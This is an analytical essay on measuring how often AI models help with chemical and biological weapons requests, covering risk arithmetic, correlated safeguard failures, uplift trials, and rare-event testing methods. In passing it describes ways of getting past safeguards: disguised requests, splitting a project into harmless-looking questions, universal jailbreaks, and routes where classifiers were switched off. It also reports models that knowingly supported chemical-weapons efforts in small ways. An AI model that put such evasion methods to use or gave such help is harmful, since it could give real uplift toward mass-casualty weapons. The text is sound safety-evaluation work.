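A rival who wants to copy the restaurant's house sauce needs more than a chatbot that gives in. The quantities have to be right, and the rival has to be able to cook. The same steps apply to weapons, and multiplying them gives the expected number of attacks to which a model contributes:

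attacks per year = attempts per year × P(model complies) × P(other safeguards miss it) × P(answer is correct and useful) × P(person can act on it)

Each probability applies only to attempts that got through the step before. The values in this example are invented:

| Step | Value | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people each make five serious attempts in a year | – | 100 |
| The model gives the help sought | 2% | 2 |
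| The other safeguards miss it | 10% | 0.2 |
| The answer is correct and useful | 25% | 0.05 |
| The person can act on it | 2% | 0.001 |

With these values, one attempt would succeed every thousand years on average. A refusal test measures only the 2 percent. Doubling that figure would double how often attempts succeed, but the other four values are much less certain. If each could be three times too high or too low, the estimate could be anything from one success in 81,000 years to one in 12.

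Even a very small probability can matter if the harm is large enough. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covers catastrophic risks from its own models, cites an estimate that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of harm in the United States. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a comparable event is an average harm of $16 billion a year.

The number of attempts is hard to establish. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the US radio station WDBO (2026), the cases include unnamed actors who tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic identified roughly 35 potentially concerning research efforts over 30 days, but this count is a poor guide to the total because the purpose of those efforts is uncertain and other misusers may have escaped notice or used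 another company's model.

The formula also overstates a model's effect if some attackers would have succeeded without it. Uplift is the difference a model makes, which Anthropic judges by the speed, scale and depth of what an actor does. If 1 in 1,000 such attackers would succeed without a model and 1.4 in 1,000 would succeed with it, the model would account for only 0.4 of those 1.4 successes.

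### Two safeguards that can fail together

Suppose a model gives dangerous help on 4 percent of dangerous requests, and a safety classifier misses 5 percent of those requests. Out of 10,000 dangerous requests, the model helps with 400. If the two safeguards fail independently, the classifier misses 5 percent of those 400, so the user gets dangerous help on 20 requests, or 0.2 percent.

But the classifier misses 500 requests, and these could include all 400 that the model answers. In that case 4 percent would get through, the same as with no classifier. The two failure rates are 4 and 5 percent in both cases, so we can't tell from them which case applies.

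The correlation *r* between the two failures determines where the result falls:

share that gets through = *pq* + *r* × √[ *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*) ]

Here *p* is the model's failure rate and *q* is the classifier's. If the correlation *r* is 0, the share is 0.2 percent. A correlation of only 0.2 raises it to about 1.1 percent, and the highest possible correlation in this example, about 0.89, raises it to the full 4 percent.

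Failures can be correlated simply because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose one dangerous request in ten is well disguised:

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Model complies | Classifier misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well disguised | 10% | 31% | 41% | 12.7% |
| Other | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 4% | 5% | 1.3% |

The two safeguards fail independently within each kind of request, but the overall share of requests that get past both is more than six times the 0.2 percent obtained by multiplying their average failure rates. A user who disguises every request well would get past both 12.7 percent of the time.

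Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A good disguise could fool both the model and a classifier that looks for harmful intent. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A filter that blocks a whole subject doesn't have to judge intent, so a convincing cover story is less likely to defeat it, but the filter also refuses many harmless requests.

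### Eleven months without biology filters

A single technical fault can also make safeguards fail together. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

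A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging needed to review the conversations later. Multiplying the failure rates of blocking and later review, as if they were independent, would therefore have understated the risk of both failing.

Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

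| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 |
| Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave | 378 |
| Other | 62 |

Staff read all 62 of the others and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

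The review is good evidence that open misuse was rare among these contractors. By the rule of three, finding no clear case among 50,000 people puts the share of misusers below about 1 in 17,000, if the search would have found every misuser. If it would have found only half of them, the limit is about 1 in 8,000. Contractors differ from the general public, so neither limit applies to ordinary users.

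The red-teaming transcripts leave more doubt. Staff read only 30 of the 378, so even if none of those 30 was harmful, about 35 of the 378 could have been. A misuser's requests would have looked normal among red-teaming transcripts, and Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. The count of 1,197 covers transcripts that looked dangerous, so it doesn't measure how often the model gave dangerous help.

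According to The Next Web, Anthropic concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is the right thing to worry about. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, thezvi would think it quite likely that they had found a route where the classifiers weren't running.

A refusal test can't detect a safeguard failure on one product if the tester uses another where every safeguard works. Anthropic was already sending identical test prompts to several cloud services to check that each blocked the same content. But in its February report, it hadn't considered the contractor platforms a possible source of risk.

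### One operational answer among many vague ones

Residual compliance gives a vague answer the same weight as usable instructions. A tester could instead weight each failure by how much harm it might do. Suppose two models each go through 1,000 dangerous conversations, and the tester gives a vague answer a weight of 1, a useful detail about one step 20, and usable instructions 1,000:

| | Vague answers | Useful details | Usable instructions | Residual compliance | Weighted total |
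|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 38 | 2 | 0 | 4% | 78 |
| Model E | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1,028 |

Model E fails a quarter as often, but its weighted total is 13 times as high. The weights are invented, but Model E ranks worse whenever usable instructions weigh more than 50 times as much as a vague answer.

A severity-weighted total is closer to what matters than a plain rate, but it is much less precise. A single conversation accounts for nearly all of Model E's total, and one such failure in 1,000 independent conversations is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The total also depends on specialists who can tell which answers someone could actually use.

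Published descriptions of failures often leave their severity unclear. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some computer-use tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". That phrase could cover anything from a harmless clerical step, which belongs near the bottom of the scale, to finding a supplier, which could belong much higher.

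Severity also depends on the user's expertise. General background may help a beginner get started, but a trained chemist may already know it. A correction to one technical detail may solve the chemist's last remaining problem, even if a beginner couldn't use it.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an uplift trial that randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

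Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together simulate producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

The rates differ by one person's result, so they provide little evidence in either direction. The 95 percent interval for their ratio is 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

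Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that access helped at all was 85.5 percent. These results make a very large average effect unlikely but are consistent with a moderate one. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

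The researchers estimated that models made completing the full core sequence 1.32 times as likely. Multiplying the 1.42-fold effect across three tasks would give almost three times, but models didn't help equally with every task. Among people with models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Models often gave wrong answers on a task that required choosing the right DNA fragments and reagents. Participants with models requested materials sooner, but requested the correct ones about as often as the other group.

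People with models still got further. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps, which a count of completed tasks would not show. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows hand movements better than text does.

The trial could overstate or understate what a real misuser would gain. Participants didn't have to equip a laboratory or obtain materials, both of which would be serious obstacles in practice. But they had only four hours of training in using models, and 40 percent of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

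### What novices achieved at a computer

Novices gained much more from models when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and tasks from eight biology test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several models from mid-2025, and others could use only the internet.

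Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7 percent with models and 5.1 percent without them, while experts without models scored 22.2 percent.

On one long virology task, people with models did no better than people without them (53 and 58 percent, respectively). Both groups received the published paper that described the key method. A model may add little once someone has the right source, so uplift depends partly on what a person could find without the model.

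Refusals don't seem to have obstructed many participants. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of those with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and they conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because some participants may have met refusals without mentioning them, and the tasks were test questions, many of which a well-designed safeguard might allow. The 89.6 percent is a share of participants, so it can't be converted into a refusal rate.

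Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but false answers could deter misusers better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. However, 83.1 percent of participants tried to verify the models' answers, and false answers would mislead honest researchers too. They would also complicate testing, since a grader who didn't check the facts would record them as compliance.

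Anthropic ran trials in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Consultants at Deloitte graded the plans.

| Trial | What it measures | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Novices who completed the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices' accuracy on computer-based biology | About 5% | Over 17% |
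| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | Score for a written plan | 25% | 42% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Score for a written plan | 25% | 63% |

Every plan written with Opus 4 contained at least one critical failure, a mistake serious enough to stop the project, so a score of 63 percent doesn't mean a 63 percent chance of success. The ratio between the scores was 2.53, below the 2.8 at which Anthropic had said stronger safeguards would be necessary. Anthropic applied them anyway because it could no longer rule out that they were needed.

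In a more recent trial with Claude Opus 4.6, specialists with doctorates wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. The protocols contained 5.6 critical failures on average. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average of at least 1.8 would rule out the higher level of concern.

All of these trials measure what people gain when a model answers freely or almost freely. Someone who gets help with only 2 percent of dangerous requests would presumably gain much less.

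### How Anthropic judges the remaining risk

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. CB-2 covers better-resourced users, such as teams backed by experts, and new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

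Both thresholds describe what a model is capable of, regardless of whether it refuses to help. A model that refused every dangerous request could still reach CB-1, because someone might find a way around the refusals or steal the model. Developers use the thresholds to determine how strong a model's safeguards need to be.

| Date | CB-1, known weapons | CB-2, new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Models with stronger safeguards may reach it; risk "very low but not negligible" | Opus 4.6 doesn't reach it; risk low, with substantial uncertainty |
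| August 2026 | Risk low but not negligible | Models may give significant uplift but don't reach the reworded threshold |
| October 2026 | Anthropic treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as reaching it | None of the three reaches it |

Anthropic moved its risk judgement from "very low" to "low" because of the contractor platforms, not because of a change in how often the models refused. It also revised its February judgement to "low", which the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls a quiet retroactive downgrade. The company's case for low risk relies mainly on classifiers, rewards for people who report weaknesses, vetting of users with special access, and protection against theft. A two-point fall in a multi-turn refusal rate alone would probably not change the judgement.

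The wording of CB-2 has also changed. In February it covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant groups. The Next Web reports that it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The same model could therefore meet the old threshold but not the new one. thezvi accepts replacing experts as a reasonable main scenario, but objects to considering only that one and thinks developers should rarely loosen their own thresholds.

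Judgements about CB-2 depend heavily on human testers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic relied mostly on red-teaming, in which the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. thezvi doubts that the model's poor strategic judgement is very reassuring, because a user may need only a tactical answer or a specific piece of knowledge.

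Anthropic has also roughly estimated the risk from new weapons, as thezvi recounts. Each potential actor has a 1 to 10 percent chance of making an attempt, each attempt has a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5 to 20 percent chance of being used per decade. Multiplying these gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per actor. The totals thezvi cites, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, would be consistent with about ten such actors.

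thezvi considers several of these values too low and points out that the chance of success should depend on how much help AI provides. The estimates span a factor of 400, so they can't show what a small change in residual compliance would do. But even thezvi, who disputes much of the reasoning, finds "low, but not negligible" reasonable for now as a summary of the biological risk.

The October judgements also led Anthropic to give its models different safeguards. Opus 5.5 has broader ones, which limit some biology research that could be used for good or harm, while Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same narrower ones as Opus 5. A refusal rate measured without safeguards wouldn't show this difference.

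### How much help does a misuser need?

People who think the remaining compliance matters little usually assume that a misuser needs sustained help. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need answers to dozens of queries over weeks or months, because making a biological weapon is long and complex. If so, a few isolated failures to refuse would be of limited use. Many ways around the safeguards also seem to make the model's answers worse, so a misuser would struggle to get reliable guidance throughout a project.

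Layered safeguards make it much harder to get sustained help. Suppose a project needs 30 useful answers. If 0.2 percent of requests get through, getting those answers would take about 15,000 requests on average. If 4 percent get through, because the model and classifier fail on the same requests, it would take about 750. The user in the earlier example who disguises every request well would need about 240.

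Each request also gives the developer a chance to notice the misuse. If a reviewer had an independent 2 percent chance of noticing each attempt, the chance of noticing at least one of 150 attempts would be 95 percent. But this only helps if someone looks for patterns across requests. In February, Anthropic said it had given less priority to reviewing conversations after the fact, because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on.

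The laboratory trial gives the assumption some support. Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each in total, and only four of the 77 completed the core sequence. For most of these novices, one or two leaked answers would not have been enough to complete it.

Those who think residual compliance matters a great deal point out that determined users can try each question more than once, although some requests fail every time. They can also reuse what works. If one approach gets past the safeguards on many different requests, a user who needs 30 answers doesn't have to get lucky 30 separate times. A test that averages over many approaches could show residual compliance of 2 percent even if one of them nearly always worked.

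Anthropic shares this concern and prioritizes finding and fixing such general methods, known as universal jailbreaks. It says that widely known ones can overcome the refusals of most current models without classifiers like its own. In February, it knew of no public method that defeated its upgraded classifiers, but fixing the ones its testers had found privately had taken longer than it hoped.

Users can also split a project into questions that each seem harmless, like the everyday research tasks in the bird flu case. Anthropic considers this an unlikely route to significant uplift because it designed its classifiers to limit such tactics. That design is a reason for some confidence, but it doesn't show how often the classifiers fail.

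The main disagreement is whether a short exchange could give a misuser enough help. thezvi argues that a misuser may lack only one or a few specific pieces of information, so a single answer could remove the obstacle. Anthropic says it can't be confident about this and expects longer assistance to help more. If short exchanges do give significant uplift, Anthropic has less confidence in its safeguards, though it still expects the safeguards to reduce the risk.

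The two positions partly concern different people. A novice who needs help with every step would gain little from a system that answers one dangerous request in 50, if those answers are scattered and often flawed, but a trained scientist with one unsolved problem could gain a great deal. Hong and colleagues' trial included no such scientists and used models from mid-2025, so it supports the reassuring view only for novices using models of that generation.

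## How should tests be designed if rare failures matter most?

A test can measure a model's usual behaviour precisely and still miss the one kind of conversation in which the model gives serious help. Testers should therefore decide what to estimate before writing any test cases.

| Quantity | Suitable test | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate in real use | A random sample of real conversations | Predicting how many failures will occur after release |
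| Failure rate in the worst test case | Many different cases, with extra runs of the suspicious ones | Finding approaches that work reliably |
| Effort before the first serious failure | Experts or automated attackers who keep trying while the tester records the time | Judging how much a determined misuser would have to invest |

### Average, worst case or effort

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) estimates average behaviour from recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message, let OpenAI's unreleased model write the next reply, and use a grading model to count the unwanted replies. For three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was much further off.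 The researchers expected one unwanted behaviour in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and it occurred in 35.2.

This method suits common problems better than weapons requests. Williams and colleagues set their detection limit for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000 replies. If ten in every million requests were dangerous and the model helped with 2 percent of them, it would give dangerous help in one of every five million replies, or 1/150 of that limit. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it doesn't capture how a user would react. Williams and colleagues still consider stress tests crucial for rare, severe failures.

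An average can hide a test case that nearly always fails, so a tester may want to know the failure rate of the worst case. The highest measured rate is a poor estimate of it, because chance alone makes some cases look bad. Suppose 100 cases all had a true failure rate of 2 percent and the tester ran each one ten times. There would be about an 80 percent chance that at least one case failed twice or more, giving it a measured rate of at least 20 percent. The tester should rerun the cases with the highest measured rates and use only the new results to estimate their true rates.

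The effort needed to get past safeguards can distinguish between systems that all fail eventually. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. A test that recorded only whether the testers succeeded would have given every system the same result. But experts needed 40 times as long to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse as they did for a model released six months earlier. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The comparison involves only two models, and more skilled testers might have needed less time for both.

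### Spending a budget of 1,000 conversations

Suppose a tester can run 1,000 conversations to estimate an average failure rate, and *ρ*, the correlation between runs of the same test case, is 0.5. The clustering formula gives very different effective sample sizes depending on how the tester divides the conversations among test cases. The last two columns assume that one case in 100 is vulnerable and fails half the time.

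| Test cases | Runs of each | Effective sample size | Vulnerable cases included, on average | Vulnerable cases that fail at least once, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 182 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 2 | 667 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 5.0 |

More cases are better both for estimating the average and for finding weaknesses. If 1 percent of cases are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of including none of them, and rerunning the same sample can't reveal what it left out.

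However, experts have to write each new case, which may cost far more than running another conversation. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of runs per case that yields the most precise average for a given amount of money:

best number of runs = √[ (cost of writing a case ÷ cost of one conversation) × (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *ρ* ]

When *ρ* is 0.5, the best number of runs per case is the square root of the cost of writing a case divided by the cost of running one conversation. If writing a case costs as much as four conversations, two runs per case is best. If it costs as much as 100, ten is best, so Anthropic's design could be economical even though its effective sample is small.

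Reruns also show how often a particular case fails. If the model gives dangerous help in a case once in 20 attempts, that case will probably pass a single run, and only repeated runs can distinguish it from a case that nearly always fails. With 1,000 conversations, a tester could run 600 cases once each, then run the 20 most worrying cases another 20 times each. The average failure rate should come only from the first 600 conversations, because the tester chose the cases in the other 400 for looking bad.

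### Grading by severity

A severity-weighted total depends on how much weight the tester gives to each kind of answer. To avoid choosing weights, the tester can report the share of conversations that reach each level of severity or a higher one. These are the shares for Models D and E from the earlier example, each tested in 1,000 conversations:

| Help at least this serious | Model D | Model E |
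|---|---|---|
| Vague answer | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Useful detail | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Usable instructions | 0% | 0.1% |

Model D looks worse at the lowest level and better at the highest, which a single rate would hide. The result at the highest level is also the least certain. By the rule of three, Model D's true rate of giving usable instructions could be as high as 0.3 percent, so this test can't establish which model is safer at that level.

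Specialists should define the grading levels before the test, ideally in terms of what a person could do with the answer. The UK AI Security Institute grades model-written laboratory protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. The institute had some of the protocols carried out in a real laboratory to check the scores. It was measuring capability. Nobody could safely carry out weapons instructions to check them, but a grader could still look for missing essential steps.

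### Reporting when the first failure occurs

A survival curve, the share of conversations still free of failure after each turn, has to allow for conversations that end early, for example because the simulated user gives up or the software crashes. The Kaplan–Meier method, which *SaFeR-Steer* uses for its curves, counts such a conversation among those at risk until it ends and leaves it out afterwards. This invented table follows 200 conversations:

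| Turn | Conversations at risk | First failures | Ended early without failure | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 38 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 160 | 4 | 36 | 2.5% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 120 | 6 | 34 | 5.0% | 91.7% |
| 4 | 80 | 4 | 26 | 5.0% | 87.1% |
| 5 | 50 | 2 | – | 4.0% | 83.6% |

The survival curve estimates that about 84 percent of conversations would stay acceptable if all ran for five turns. The plain appropriate response rate is higher, at 91 percent (18 of the 200 conversations failed), because it counts conversations that ended without failing after one or two turns as passes. The hazard column shows that the risk was highest in the third and fourth turns.

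The estimate assumes that conversations that ended early would have faced the same risk as those that continued. If the simulated user mostly gave up when the model was firm, the curve would overstate the risk. In a test of the whole system, the tester should count a conversation that a safety classifier shut down as a success through to the last turn, because the user could get nothing more from it.

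*TAF-MED* (2026) shows how much a single-turn result can leave out. It covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves medically. Models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4 percent of first replies, 63.0 percent of second replies and 53.1 percent of third replies. In 71.6 percent of conversations, at least one reply contained unsafe guidance, so survival after three turns was 28.4 percent. Among conversations with a safe first reply, the share that later became unsafe ranged from 24.4 percent for Grok 4.3 to 96.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

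A tester who fits a smooth curve to such data needs one that allows the hazard to change. *Time-To-Inconsistency* recommends models in which risk can accelerate, because the hazard in its conversations was not constant. A table like the one above requires no assumption about how the hazard changes. It also works for expert testing if hours replace turns. If an expert stops after 16 hours without success, those hours are recorded as time at risk, not as proof that the system is secure.

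### Adding harmless conversations and separating the safeguards

When a test includes matched harmless conversations, graders should label replies as help or refusal without knowing the user's aim, so that their expectations are less likely to affect the labels. Over-refusal is usually more common than dangerous help, so measuring it takes fewer conversations. If a model wrongly refuses in 20 percent of harmless conversations, testing 200 independent ones estimates that rate with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that all developers report over-refusal on shared benchmarks and break down safeguard performance by type of biological risk.

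Because a model and its classifier can fail on the same requests, a tester needs to know how each performs alone and how they perform together. One efficient way to measure this is to have the classifier record what it would block without blocking it. The tester can then use the same conversations to find where the model gave dangerous help, where the classifier missed dangerous content, and where both failed.

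That approach can't replace a test of the complete system. A real block interrupts the conversation, and the user may respond by rewording the request or splitting it into parts, so the tester also needs conversations in which the classifier actually blocks. GovAI recommends assessing each major way of offering a model separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the released product. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

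### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are so rare that a test of practical size will probably not contain any. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates their frequency from a smaller test. The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it contains the harmful content. Two queries may both get a refusal on the first attempt even though one would succeed once in 100 attempts and the other once in a million.

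Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *A* × *n*^(−*b*)

and estimate *A* and *b* from the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 percent and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1 percent. Then −ln *Q* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter, when *n* grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a quarter, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will succeed about 0.6 percent of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 2 percent.

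The formula assumes that, after a mathematical transformation, the values for the few queries with the highest probabilities follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard distributions for extreme values. The assumption could fail if a few queries succeed for a different reason from the rest. If one unusual approach works but appears only once in 50,000 queries, the ten best queries out of 1,000 probably won't include it.

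Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but some missed badly, and the average error corresponded to a factor of about 50. A simpler method had an average error of a factor of about 250 and was too low in 72 percent of forecasts, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more worrying here because they can lead a developer to release a model with a failure it could have fixed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes scoring such methods with an adjustable penalty for errors in each direction.

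Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could express the same content in many ways. In a smaller test with whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but the probabilities were much higher and so easier to measure. Jones and colleagues also assume that users send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test and don't adapt to the model's replies. Forecasts could therefore be much too low for persistent users in multi-turn conversations, who do adapt.

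Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, present a more efficient way to measure the probability of a harmful reply without relying on a fixed sentence. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. If 100 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and the altered model is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them, the estimate for the original is 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or one in 10,000. In their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

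The results from Angell and colleagues also show why a single run per query can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful queries when sampled once per query, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0 percent when sampled 10,000 times per query. Small changes in wording also mattered. Rewording one question raised Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19 percent. The researchers could still forecast the worst case among new queries fairly well from a sample of queries that included such rewordings.

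The method requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require building an altered version of the model. It repeatedly shifts sampling towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure, but it also needs the model's internal signals to recognise those replies.

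*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare failures using only prompts and replies. The method finds the prompts with the most severe replies, generates more prompts like them and repeats. If each of three steps keeps the most severe tenth, and 30 percent of the final replies pass the threshold for serious failure, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues tested the method on overlong and repetitive replies, not dangerous ones. Their estimates varied substantially with the starting prompts, so they warn against interpreting them as rates in real use.

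None of this has yet solved the problem for multi-turn conversations. Angell and colleagues outline a version of their method for conversations with a simulated user, but they tested only single queries. The correction would have to multiply together one factor per turn, so errors would probably grow as conversations got longer.

### Publishing prompts or withholding them

If a tester publishes the prompts and replies, other researchers can check whether the requests were dangerous and whether the replies were graded correctly. But someone planning misuse might learn from the prompts what to ask, and transcripts of failures might contain dangerous help.

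*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that partly resolves this conflict. Under its 28 criteria, developers report details such as the number of questions, an example question, the grading method, the active safeguards and the uncertainty of the results. When a detail is too hazardous to publish, the developer shows it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publishes that party's statement. The standard is designed for tests of what models know and can do, but most of its criteria also apply to refusal tests.

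In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of 16 of the 23 criteria was fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met any of the other seven, which include printing an example question and stating what result would have disproved the report's conclusions. All three researchers helped write STREAM, so this wasn't an independent trial of the standard. The developers had also published their reports before STREAM existed.

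In the study, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test where models chose one correct answer. When the test's creators required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The improvement didn't show in the easier format, so readers need details such as the format as well as the test's name.

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts information into three levels by how widely it should be shared. It recommends that developers publish their general methods, main findings and one example question with hazardous details removed. Detailed methods should go only to trusted experts, and specific weaknesses only to those who need to know about them, such as the developer or a government agency. Developers can share a weakness more widely once it has been fixed or after a set period,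 such as 12 months.

For a multi-turn refusal test, a developer could publish the number of failures in each test case, identifying each case only by a code number. An entry such as "Case 17: three failures in ten runs" would not help anyone misuse a model, but the full list would let readers calculate *ρ*, compare models case by case and see whether one case accounted for most of the failures.

Government institutes already work under similar restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute publishes its overall results but not the details of its high-risk tasks. NTI, a security non-profit, has set up a working group on biological evaluations with Concordia AI, including experts from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Shared procedures could help when someone questions a model's safeguards after release. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos”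 Moment*, US officials had to improvise when this happened with Claude Fable.

### Cost, secrecy and training to the test

Better tests cost more because specialists have to write more cases and grade severity. To reduce the cost, testers could stop sampling queries that are clearly not among the most dangerous, as Jones and colleagues suggest, since only the highest probabilities affect the forecast. Specialists could also read only the flagged conversations and a random sample of the others. For a developer with limited money, a small test of the most serious subjects may be more useful than a large one that covers every kind of harm equally.

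Secrecy is harder to overcome. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real user conversations, although these provide the best evidence of how models behave in use. Public collections of chats are a partial substitute. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from one such collection, WildChat, were weaker but still informative. But WildChat probably contains few serious weapons requests, so outsiders still depend on developers or government institutes for evidence about those.

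A developer can also train a model to pass a known test without making it safer in general. Reed and colleagues argue that a tester can publish one example from a private test and keep the rest secret, because one example reveals little. A tester can also keep some cases sealed and compare a model's results on them with its results on cases the developer has seen. Suppose a new model behaves acceptably in 99 percent of conversations from cases its developer has had for a year, but in only 93 percent from sealed cases. The sealed cases might be harder. To check, the tester can run both sets on an older model whose developer had seen neither. If the older model does equally well on both, the new model has probably learned the cases its developer had.

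Training on failed cases is still worthwhile, because it may fix a real weakness. The tester then needs new cases on the same subject to check whether the fix works beyond the conversations used in training.
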